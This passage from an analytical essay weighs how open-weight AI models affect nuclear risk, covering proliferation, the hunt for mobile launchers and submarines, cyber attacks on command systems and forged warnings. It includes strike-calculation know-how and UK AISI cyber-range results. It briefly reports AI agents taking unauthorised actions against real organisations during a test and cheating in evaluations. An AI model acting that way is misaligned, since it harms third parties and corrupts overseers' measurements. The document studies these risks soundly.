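A sanctioned state with its own nuclear engineers, which Libya seems to have lacked, could use a new open-weight model to save them time on calculations, software, translation and finding faults. Earlier open-weight models can already do some of this, so another release would add less than the first did. The state would still have to obtain specialised parts and run a plant without anyone noticing.

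A government hiding a weapons programme may value the privacy of a downloaded model more than better answers. But this gain is smaller than it seems, because without it a careful government would have relied on its engineers and an older model rather than send its secrets to a foreign company.

The strongest argument for a larger effect is that a model might let the state employ fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about a programme has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of exposing it. With 300 people, the chance that it stays secret for five years is

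0.999^(300 × 5) = about 22 per cent.

With 200 people, the chance is about 37 per cent. Governments value such human sources. The Business Times reports that the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

But the Nth Country estimate suggests that most of the staff would be people who build and operate the plant, and a model could replace them less easily than analysts and designers. If a model replaced only ten people out of 300, the chance of keeping the secret would rise from 22 to about 23 per cent.

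For a state that has engineers, open-weight models would probably make a weapons programme somewhat faster and slightly easier to hide. The added speed could still matter if the state built a weapon before other governments had agreed on a response. This is most likely for a state that already has highly enriched uranium, as Iran does.

### What another nuclear-armed state would change

The older nuclear powers could still retaliate against a new nuclear state, but they would be less willing to act against it. An American president, for example, might hesitate to fight a conventional war against it, or to defend one of its neighbours, if it could destroy an American city in response.

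A new arsenal could also make a crisis less stable, especially if it consisted of a few weapons at known bases. The new nuclear state's neighbours might want weapons too. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, so 36 pairs of nuclear states could face each other in a crisis. A tenth state would add nine pairs, though most of those pairs would have no quarrel.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that new nuclear states could make war less likely, because even a small arsenal makes leaders cautious. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations control nuclear weapons, and that these organisations make mistakes and have their own interests. Waltz's argument is more convincing for a state whose weapons can survive an attack than for one that has just built its first. It also barely applies to the years before a state has a usable weapon.

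Governments sometimes attack a country they suspect of developing nuclear weapons before it can build one. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A second war with Iran began in February 2026, and according to The Business Times, President Trump has long insisted that its purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. A government may attack because it suspects a secret programme, even if none exists. The release of an open-weight model could therefore make preventive war more likely if it convinced governments that such programmes had become much easier to hide, even if the model was of little use to the engineers.

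### Why one terrorist bomb is a different problem

A country attacked with one terrorist nuclear bomb would still be able to retaliate, but it might not have anyone to retaliate against. A government may be discouraged from supplying terrorists with nuclear material by the fear that investigators will trace it. That fear does much less to prevent theft, because a country whose material is stolen did not choose to supply it.

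Locks, guards and careful accounting of nuclear material reduce the risk of theft, as does getting rid of highly enriched uranium where civilian plants can operate without it. These measures work whether the thief planned with an open-weight model, a closed one or none.

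## Finding missiles and submarines before they can fire

One major power could disarm another only by destroying almost all of the other's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. Missiles in silos are the easiest to target because silos don't move. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If misses were independent, firing three of the 2017 warheads at each of a rival's 200 silos would have about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all.

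Second-strike capability therefore depends increasingly on weapons that are hard to find. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. The United States, Russia and China have missile submarines, and Britain relies on submarines alone. To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker has to complete four steps.

| Step | What AI can do | What else limits the attacker |
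|---|---|---|
| Detect a possible target | Search more images and recordings than analysts can | Whether a sensor covers the right place |
| Identify it | Compare its shape, heat or sound with known examples | Sharpness of the data, decoys |
| Track it | Combine reports from several sensors and predict movement | Gaps in coverage |
| Strike in time | Match weapons to targets and plan the timing | Number, speed and accuracy of weapons, and links to redirect them |

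AI probably helps most with the first two steps. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can process, and that pictures of Chinese launchers on parade in Beijing could help train software to recognise them. However, parade pictures are a poor guide to how the same launchers look from orbit when they are covered by nets.

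Even good software would raise many false alarms because launchers are rare. If a region contained 100 launchers and 100,000 ordinary trucks, software that flagged 95 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the trucks would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks. A better model that flagged only 0.1 per cent of the trucks would reduce the false alarms to 100, but the defender could then build 300 decoys. If the model flagged 95 per cent of the decoys, it would raise another 285 false alarms, and only about one in five flagged vehicles would be a launcher.

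### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher may drive away before a weapon reaches it. If it can travel in any direction at 50 km/h, it could be anywhere in a circle that grows with the time t, in hours, since the attacker last saw it:

area = π × (50 × t)²

The last column of the table assumes that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, and it ignores gaps and overlaps between the explosions.

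| Time since last sighting | Possible area | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 218 km² | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 km² | 69 |
| 1 hour | 7,850 km² | 278 |
| 90 minutes | 17,670 km² | 625 |

Faster analysis can greatly reduce the area a launcher could reach before a missile arrives. Suppose analysts need an hour to find the launcher in a satellite picture, and the missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive, roughly the flight time between the United States and Russia or China. The launcher has had 90 minutes to move. If software cut the analysis to five minutes, the launcher would have only 35 minutes, and the area would shrink by 85 per cent, to about 2,670 square kilometres.

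But even if analysis were instant, the weapon would take 30 minutes to arrive, and the attacker would have to cover the 1,960 square kilometres the launcher could have reached by then. To reduce that area, the attacker would need to fire from closer, or keep tracking the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight. Even with a ten-minute delay, destroying 100 launchers would take about 800 warheads, more than half of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy.

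Launchers can't drive at 50 km/h through forests and rivers, so the area they could reach is smaller than the formula suggests. But the formula applies only if the attacker has already spotted the launcher, and crews can avoid being seen by waiting in tunnels or under bridges and driving in short bursts at night. They can also drive faster, and a 20 per cent increase in speed would enlarge the possible area by 44 per cent.

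### Destroying every launcher

Suppose the attacker overcomes all this and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average, five survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is

0.95^100 = about 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

The attacker would need a 99.3 per cent success rate against each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all. Small arsenals are much less safe. If a country has only five launchers, an attacker with a 95 per cent success rate against each has a 77 per cent chance of destroying them all.

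In practice, failures would be correlated, because the attacks on all the launchers would rely on the same satellites, software and intelligence. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of a perfect strike rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent chance of retaliation from all 100 launchers should still deter an attacker with far more to lose than to gain.

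Correlation therefore makes a disarming strike more plausible but its failure more disastrous, and the attacker can't reliably tell in advance whether the strike will succeed. It can test its software on old images and its missiles on a range, but it can't rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Defenders can add to this doubt by keeping several kinds of weapons, since a method for finding trucks won't also locate submarines.

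Some people think deterrence can work even if the attacker is less sure of failure. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school of thought in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Pessimists worry more about a leader who expects war anyway and might strike first to face five missiles instead of 100.

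### Why submarines are harder to find

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Low-frequency sound travels a long way under water, but the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help pick out their faint sounds and combine sonar with other evidence, such as disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field or slight surface wakes that satellite radar might detect.

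In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, really improves detection, and only incrementally. He concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to the missile submarines that can survive today.

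Better sensors can also help the side that is hiding. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can use the same technologies to detect whatever is hunting its submarines. Clark and Walton report that China and Russia have placed networks of fixed and mobile sensors in nearby seas and back them with ships and aircraft. These networks make it more dangerous for American submarines to enter those waters and follow Chinese or Russian ones.

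According to the Belfer Center, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during some periods of the Cold War. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and partly to geography, since they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He says the advantage was brief and never enough for a disarming strike. Still, the episode shows that a navy can be slow to notice that its opponent has found its submarines.

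To do the same to American submarines today, an opponent would need equipment across millions of square miles of ocean. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can't easily communicate in secret, and the United States can sabotage seabed sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines. A hearing record from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, USCC (2026), describes heavy Chinese investment in seabed sensors, underwater drones and ocean mapping. A downloaded model supplies none of this equipment, and it probably wasn't trained on recordings of modern submarines, because navies keep them secret.

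The best reason to doubt these reassuring assessments is that AI might speed up research. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's website, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that ten years bring a century's worth of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, the science of detection would be 50 years ahead of what the submarine's designers had expected by the time it retired. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the new sensors. But submarines take so long to replace that a defender's fleet could become vulnerable even if the attacker also needed a decade.

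### The argument over better sensing

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the best-known proponents of the view that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals, which they set out in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press also think that cuts in nuclear arsenals make the problem worse by leaving an attacker fewer targets.

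Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge, and they expect that the most powerful countries can keep theirs secure. Their argument is therefore strongest for small arsenals, as the calculation with five launchers suggests. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for their judgement about American missile submarines. The objection matters because those submarines are enough to deter a strike on the United States, even if its silos are vulnerable. The objection does little to reassure a country that has only a few truck-mounted launchers.

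A November 2025 report by Shaw and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, argues that secrecy protects nuclear forces less than it used to because companies now sell detailed satellite pictures and because people and machines leave a trail of data, which it calls "digital exhaust". For example, Russia blamed its soldiers' use of mobile phones for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023. In June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near five Russian air bases and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

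These examples show that nuclear forces can be vulnerable to fairly cheap attacks, but neither involved finding a missile launcher on patrol or a submarine at sea. An air base does not move, and soldiers can leave their phones behind. The report also relies on expert opinion and does not test how well any of the proposed methods would work.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help those hiding weapons more than those looking for them. According to Shaw and colleagues, he expects it to become easier to put false data into an opponent's systems than to recognise them as false. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that would preserve deterrence by making a disarming strike less certain to succeed. Shaw and colleagues, however, say such a change would undermine confidence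 in deterrence as states practise it today. Both could be right, since false data can protect a state's ability to retaliate by hiding its launchers, but could also provoke retaliation by falsely showing an incoming attack.

*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) stresses how simple the countermeasures can be. Russia or China could cover roads with nets, build decoys, make launchers send fewer radio signals or feed false information into channels that American intelligence monitors. A country does not need AI as good as its opponent's to do most of this. But a decoy may have to fool cameras, radar and heat sensors at the same time, and the defender may not know whether it is working. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods of finding them as evolving in response to each other, so an advantage for either side may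 not last.

An advantage from AI could still last long enough to matter. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could upset mutual assured destruction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that this could happen if AI research becomes automated and capabilities suddenly jump. This is a serious reason to worry about AI and deterrence, but releasing models openly would tend to narrow such a lead.

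*The AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a February 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a way to sort out these disagreements. According to the report, AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. A disarming strike that relied on one system to find every launcher would have a single point of failure. CNAS also notes that China's growing arsenal is turning a two-way nuclear contest into a three-way one. An attacker that used most of its warheads against one rival would have few left to deter the other.

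For now, the evidence suggests that the large nuclear powers can keep enough of their forces hidden. I am less confident that a small arsenal of mobile missiles is safe, and even less confident in predictions about submarines in the 2040s.

### Why the fear of being found matters

A government may change its forces because it thinks a rival can find them, even if the rival can't. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Since the ability to locate submarines is secret, the state would have to guess whether its rival had it.

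Suppose a government wants about five launchers to survive a first strike. If it thinks a rival could destroy 80 per cent of its launchers, it needs 25. If it later believes the rival could destroy 95 per cent, it needs 100. But if the rival can still destroy only 80 per cent, 20 launchers would survive instead of five. The rival would then face a much larger threat and may build more weapons in response.

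Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a worried state to build more warheads, put more of them on mobile launchers and perhaps let launcher crews fire without waiting for orders. Giving crews this authority reduces the radio traffic that an enemy could intercept, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake. They think the danger is greatest in countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

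An open release could add to this fear, because anyone could use the model to show publicly how much it can find in satellite images. There is little evidence that this has happened. China was already expanding its arsenal before capable open-weight models existed, and had other reasons, including American missile defences.

### Commercial pictures and downloadable models

The clearest recent case of commercial AI tracking military forces came before the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. From 20 February, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite pictures of American forces gathering in the Middle East. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reports that AI tools labelled the aircraft by type and highlighted missile defences.

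FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* reports that MizarVision also tracked two American aircraft carriers. For one of them, it used flight-tracking software to follow a patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier was operating. Iran later attacked several sites the company had shown. The attacks don't prove that Iran used the pictures, but Infostart's *Eddig csak a hírszerzésnek voltak ilyen felvételeik* (2026), a Hungarian report relaying ABC News, says American intelligence believes it did.

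These reports are good evidence that a private company can give a weaker state useful information for targeting, but much weaker evidence that nuclear forces can be found. The aircraft stood in the open at known bases, and a carrier, at more than 300 metres long, is too big to hide under a bridge. None of the reports identifies the AI model that MizarVision used, so they don't show whether open weights made a difference.

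Verkkouutiset's *Kiinalaiset satelliittikuvat näyttävät USA:n asevoimien ryhmitystä lähes reaaliajassa*, a Finnish report, says MizarVision has no satellites of its own and relies on data from the European Space Agency and six private Chinese operators. The largest, Chang Guang, has more than 120 satellites in its network. Iran has about a dozen satellites and can't continuously take sharp pictures. Analysts could have labelled the aircraft without the AI, though more slowly, but not without the pictures.

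The United States has had Chang Guang under sanctions since April 2025 over allegations that it supplied targeting data to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. If the allegations are true, the Houthis got their data from a company with satellites, and a downloaded model could not have replaced that company.

Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the US government asked private satellite companies to limit distribution of images of the region because Iran might use them to target American troops. Such requests have less influence on Chinese suppliers.

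Image-analysis models have been free to download for years. In 2023, Meta published one that outlines objects in pictures, and IBM and NASA published another trained on satellite images. Each pixel in those satellite images covers about 30 metres, which is too coarse to show a truck clearly, so anyone looking for launchers would have to train the model further on sharper pictures. A new general-purpose model could help write the software and compare the images with written reports. No one has publicly measured how much it would help find mobile launchers beyond what these older tools can already do.

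### Whether a capable attacker would need the download

A state able to attempt a disarming strike would need many satellites or undersea sensors, secure communications and hundreds of accurate weapons. It would also have secret images and recordings to train its own models on. The United States can also buy tracking from its own companies. *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a Navy contract for AI from the satellite company Vantor to identify ships that try to avoid notice. China has leading AI developers of its own.

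Russia is the most plausible exception. An expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed said Russia has good sensors, space launch and plenty of military hardware, but lacks the people to compete in emerging technologies over the long run. An open-weight model could help Russian engineers analyse secret images. However, Russia could adapt models that are already public, and better image analysis would not reveal where American submarines are in the deep ocean.

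Open-weight models would do even less to help states with fewer satellites and missiles carry out a disarming strike. These states might use a downloaded model and commercial satellite images to locate bombers on a runway or count submarines in port. That could make an attack on those bases more damaging, but submarines already at sea could still retaliate.

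## Cyber attacks on nuclear command and warning systems

Breaking into a computer network takes mostly skill and time, and an AI model can supply some of the skill and save some of the time. An attacker trying to find and destroy hidden launchers would need satellites, sensors and hundreds of warheads, which a model cannot supply. An open release could therefore help an attacker more directly with cyber attacks than with any other route to weakening deterrence, if the networks that control nuclear weapons resemble the ones that models can already break into.

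### How an intrusion could affect deterrence

An intruder in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems might block a warning or an order to retaliate. The chance of retaliation is the chance that weapons survive multiplied by the chance that the order gets through, so cutting communications could help an attacker as much as sinking submarines. But the block would have to start at the right moment and last, because a surviving submarine can wait days for an order. Britain's prime minister also leaves a sealed letter on each missile submarine with instructions in case the government is destroyed.

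An intruder might create a false message, such as a warning of missiles that nobody has fired. A false warning is most dangerous for a state that plans to launch before incoming missiles land, because its leaders have only minutes to check it.

Discovering an intrusion can also do harm. Engineers who find hostile software in a communications network may not know whether a rival put it there to listen or to cut the link later, and they can't prove that they have found all of it. Ordinary faults can raise the same doubt. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 missiles for most of an hour. In a crisis, such a failure could easily look like the work of an intruder.

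How much a discovery should worry a government depends on what else is happening. Suppose that a rival planning an attack would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving traces in the network, and a rival with no such plan, which might still be spying, would have a 30 per cent chance. In peacetime, leaders think there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival is planning an attack. After the discovery, they should put it at

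(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = about 3 per cent.

If they had started at 20 per cent because of a crisis, the same discovery would take them to 43 per cent.

A government this frightened might prepare to launch sooner, let local commanders fire on their own authority or automate more of the process. Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely, even if the intruder never blocks or forges a message. Lalwani and Winter-Levy likewise warned in their 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez that AI could force dangerously short response times without undermining deterrence itself. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) expects most nuclear states to avoid automating their warning and command systems further, but makes an exception for a state that fears for its second-strike capability.

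The intruder may also misjudge the situation, because it can't fully test its secret access without risking discovery. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which groups of players acted out a crisis. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Some of those groups might have launched without one, and players in a game risk nothing, but the results are a reason to doubt that leaders would leave such an exploit unused.

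### What open-weight models can do in cyber tests

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models. One part of the study gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short exercises, each testing a particular skill. The exercises ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring an expert with at least ten years' experience.

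The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main range, The Last Ones, is the same 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. It takes place on a company network of about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts.

On the exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. This estimate understates V4 Pro's lag on the range, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

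UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the exercise results because it has few ranges. When a model stalls partway through a range, the result doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. In a separate post that month, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some scores may reflect unintended shortcuts.

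UK AISI also warned that the narrower lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table includes these results with those for open-weight models, with a dash where the average is missing.

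| Model | Weights | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 succeeded once, about three months after a closed model first did. TechInformed's *Open-Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* confirms that UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

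Other tests also show that K3 has new attack capabilities but still trails the best closed models. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which involves research on real targets. In a test of flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

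A low success rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. Twenty attempts with a 10 per cent chance each give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and UK AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Failed attempts have no consequences on the range. If each failure on a guarded network had an even chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success over twenty attempts would fall to about 18 per cent.

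chance of eventual success = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = about 18 per cent

A model that succeeded 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the best closed models do on the range, would have a 79 per cent chance of succeeding under the same rule. Open-weight models are therefore furthest behind closed ones where a failed attempt has serious consequences, as it would in a military network.

### What separates a range from NC3

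UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test range has no active defenders, and its designers built in a path to the target. Someone attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would have to find a way in and could not assume that any path led to the target.

There is also no single network to take over. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Militaries keep their most sensitive networks off the internet, but such networks can still be attacked. *Out of the Loop Again* gives the example of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, whose network was also offline. Two governments provided the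 resources for that attack, and a group with a downloaded model could not count on similar help.

Some nuclear command equipment is very old. In 2016, government auditors reported that an American system for sending nuclear messages still used a 1970s computer and eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. Old equipment can have known weaknesses that were never fixed, but it often has fewer connections and less software to attack.

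Secrecy about nuclear systems also makes a model less useful to an attacker. The browser code that K3 attacked in the test is public, and so are many descriptions of that code's past flaws. A model's training data are unlikely to include the code of a nuclear communications system. An attacker would probably have to steal the design first, and would want a copy of the equipment to practise on.

Redundancy means that blocking one link is not enough. The United States can send orders by satellite and through aircraft that relay messages to submarines, and it keeps a flying command post in case an attack destroys the ones on the ground. If there were five independent ways of reaching a submarine, and an attacker had an even chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five would be

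0.5^5 = about 3 per cent.

As with the submarines, the calculation assumes that each link fails independently of the others. If all five links ran the same faulty software, one flaw could be enough to disable them all, and counting the links would not reveal that shared weakness.

Warning systems have a similar protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American system compares two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. An intruder who forged data from one would still have to forge matching data from the other. People provide a further check, and the 2022 review of American nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Human review helps more against a false warning than against a blocked order, because a duty officer can question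 a strange message but can't act on one that never arrives.

### Suppliers, shared satellites and new software

An attacker who can't get into a military network may find it easier to get into a company that makes parts for it. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed cybersecurity at the NNSA, the nuclear stockpile agency. It recommended closer monitoring of subcontractors, among other changes. HSToday reports that three of the seven contractors responsible for checking their subcontractors' security did not think their contracts required them to do so.

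A year later, the GAO found in *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) that the NNSA was still trying to list the systems that might be vulnerable. According to HSToday's summary of the report, factories and other sites could contain hundreds of thousands of these systems. Because current warheads are old, they contain little digital technology that is at risk. Warheads due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

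These findings concern warheads and factories rather than command networks. They matter mainly because an intrusion at a factory could make leaders doubt that their weapons would work. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an NC3 audit in January 2026 to assess how effectively the department reduces cyber risks to high-risk systems, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

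NC3 also overlaps with systems for conventional war. The Congressional Research Service reports that one group of protected American satellites carries communications for both nuclear and conventional forces, and that some warning radars also serve missile defence. A rival fighting a conventional war might attack these systems to slow down ships and aircraft. The United States could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

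The overlap is likely to grow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, with AI sorting the incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. The Defense Department has also sought to use commercial systems. Adding connections could create more routes for sending orders, but also more entry points for intruders.

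The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising American nuclear command, control and communications would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. In a 2026 statement to the U.S. House of Representatives, the Air Force cited adversaries' advances in cyber, space and conventional weapons among the reasons for rebuilding the nuclear forces and their command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that simple forms of AI already work in areas such as early-warning sensors.

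New software can be at least as secure as old equipment, because engineers can design it with modern attacks in mind. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also suggests that automated networks could repair themselves after an attack. However, modernisation removes some of the protection that old equipment gained from its obscurity, while AI models are getting better at finding flaws in modern software.

Nearly all this evidence is American, because the United States publishes far more about its weaknesses than other nuclear states do. A smaller nuclear state may have simpler networks with fewer entry points for attackers, but it may also have fewer backup systems.

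### A bet that the systems will hold

In 2026, researchers including van Buuren and Pelopidas responded to Claude Mythos by arguing that nuclear policy amounts to a bet that command and warning systems will not fail. The argument is hard to dismiss because people outside government cannot calculate the odds. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds that the United States regularly tests its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system but keeps the performance data secret, so the public does not know the overall probability that an order would get through.

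Even the full test data would leave doubt about the system's reliability. Nautilus lists twice-yearly tests that simulate a missile launch. If all 40 tests over 20 years succeeded, the record would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Tests under ordinary conditions also provide little evidence of how the system would perform under deliberate attack, because an intelligent opponent looks for untested conditions.

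Still, the policy is a bet, but not necessarily a bad one. Long before AI, governments already had to trust command systems they could not fully test. Mythos is evidence that attackers' tools have improved, but its results come from test ranges without active defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on various cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. That is only mildly reassuring about open releases, because the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that users can't remove.

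The timing is a stronger reason for concern. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. That lag of four to seven months may be enough for a company to update its software, but the current American work on NC3 spans at least a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that it is unclear whether credible changes to present strategic systems could protect them against weaknesses that AI finds. Defenders can respond faster where they only need to disconnect a link or correct a program, and they can start by using the best closed models to look for flaws.

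### Who would gain from a downloaded model

A major power's intelligence service has its own hackers and tools, and perhaps spies who can supply the designs that a model lacks. It may also have better models than the open-weight ones. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Security Agency had access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was holding the model back because of its hacking abilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* suggests that states could use open-weight models to work faster and support their human operators, but a state with its own models can do this without them.

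A smaller state with skilled hackers but no leading AI company could use a downloaded model to attack suppliers and ordinary military networks continuously. But to disarm a nuclear opponent, it would have to block the order to retaliate and then destroy the weapons before the opponent restored communications, and few states have the forces to attempt this. A smaller state is more likely to make the opponent doubt its command and warning systems, whether or not it intends to.

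Armed groups and criminals gain the most from open-weight models, relative to what they could do before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by RUSI, judges that the spread of open-source and commercial models will make cyber intrusion easier for a growing range of actors. But these groups are the furthest from being able to break into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and they have no missiles to follow up a cyber attack. Their easiest targets are likely to be suppliers and commercial networks.

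Some intrusions may happen without anyone ordering them. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI identified and investigated the incident, but someone running a downloaded model at home might never notice that it had attacked a defence contractor.

If more hackers broke into these systems, finding traces of an intrusion would be weaker evidence that a rival was planning an attack. Suppose, in the crisis example above, that hackers unconnected with the rival raised the chance of finding traces from 30 to 60 per cent when no attack was planned. Leaders who found traces should then put the chance that the rival was planning an attack at slightly less than 30 per cent, instead of 43 per cent. But they would find traces in about two crises out of three, instead of two out of five.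 To judge the evidence correctly, they would also have to know how common unrelated intrusions were, and a frightened government might blame its rival for all of them.

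## Forged evidence, false warnings and doubt about who attacked

A forger can mislead a leader about an attack without breaking into a warning system. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert for about a day. The American secretary of state phoned the real minister, who denied making the call.

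The hoaxer in 2008 needed only a telephone and a confident manner, so that call is the baseline for judging what AI adds to such attempts. AI has since made impersonation easier. In 2025, according to the Lowy Institute, someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from his counterparts. The institute worries about similar attempts on officials with access to nuclear controls.

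### Where checks could catch a forgery

| Forgery | How it could reach a leader | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call from a rival | A switchboard or a personal phone | Calling back on an official line |
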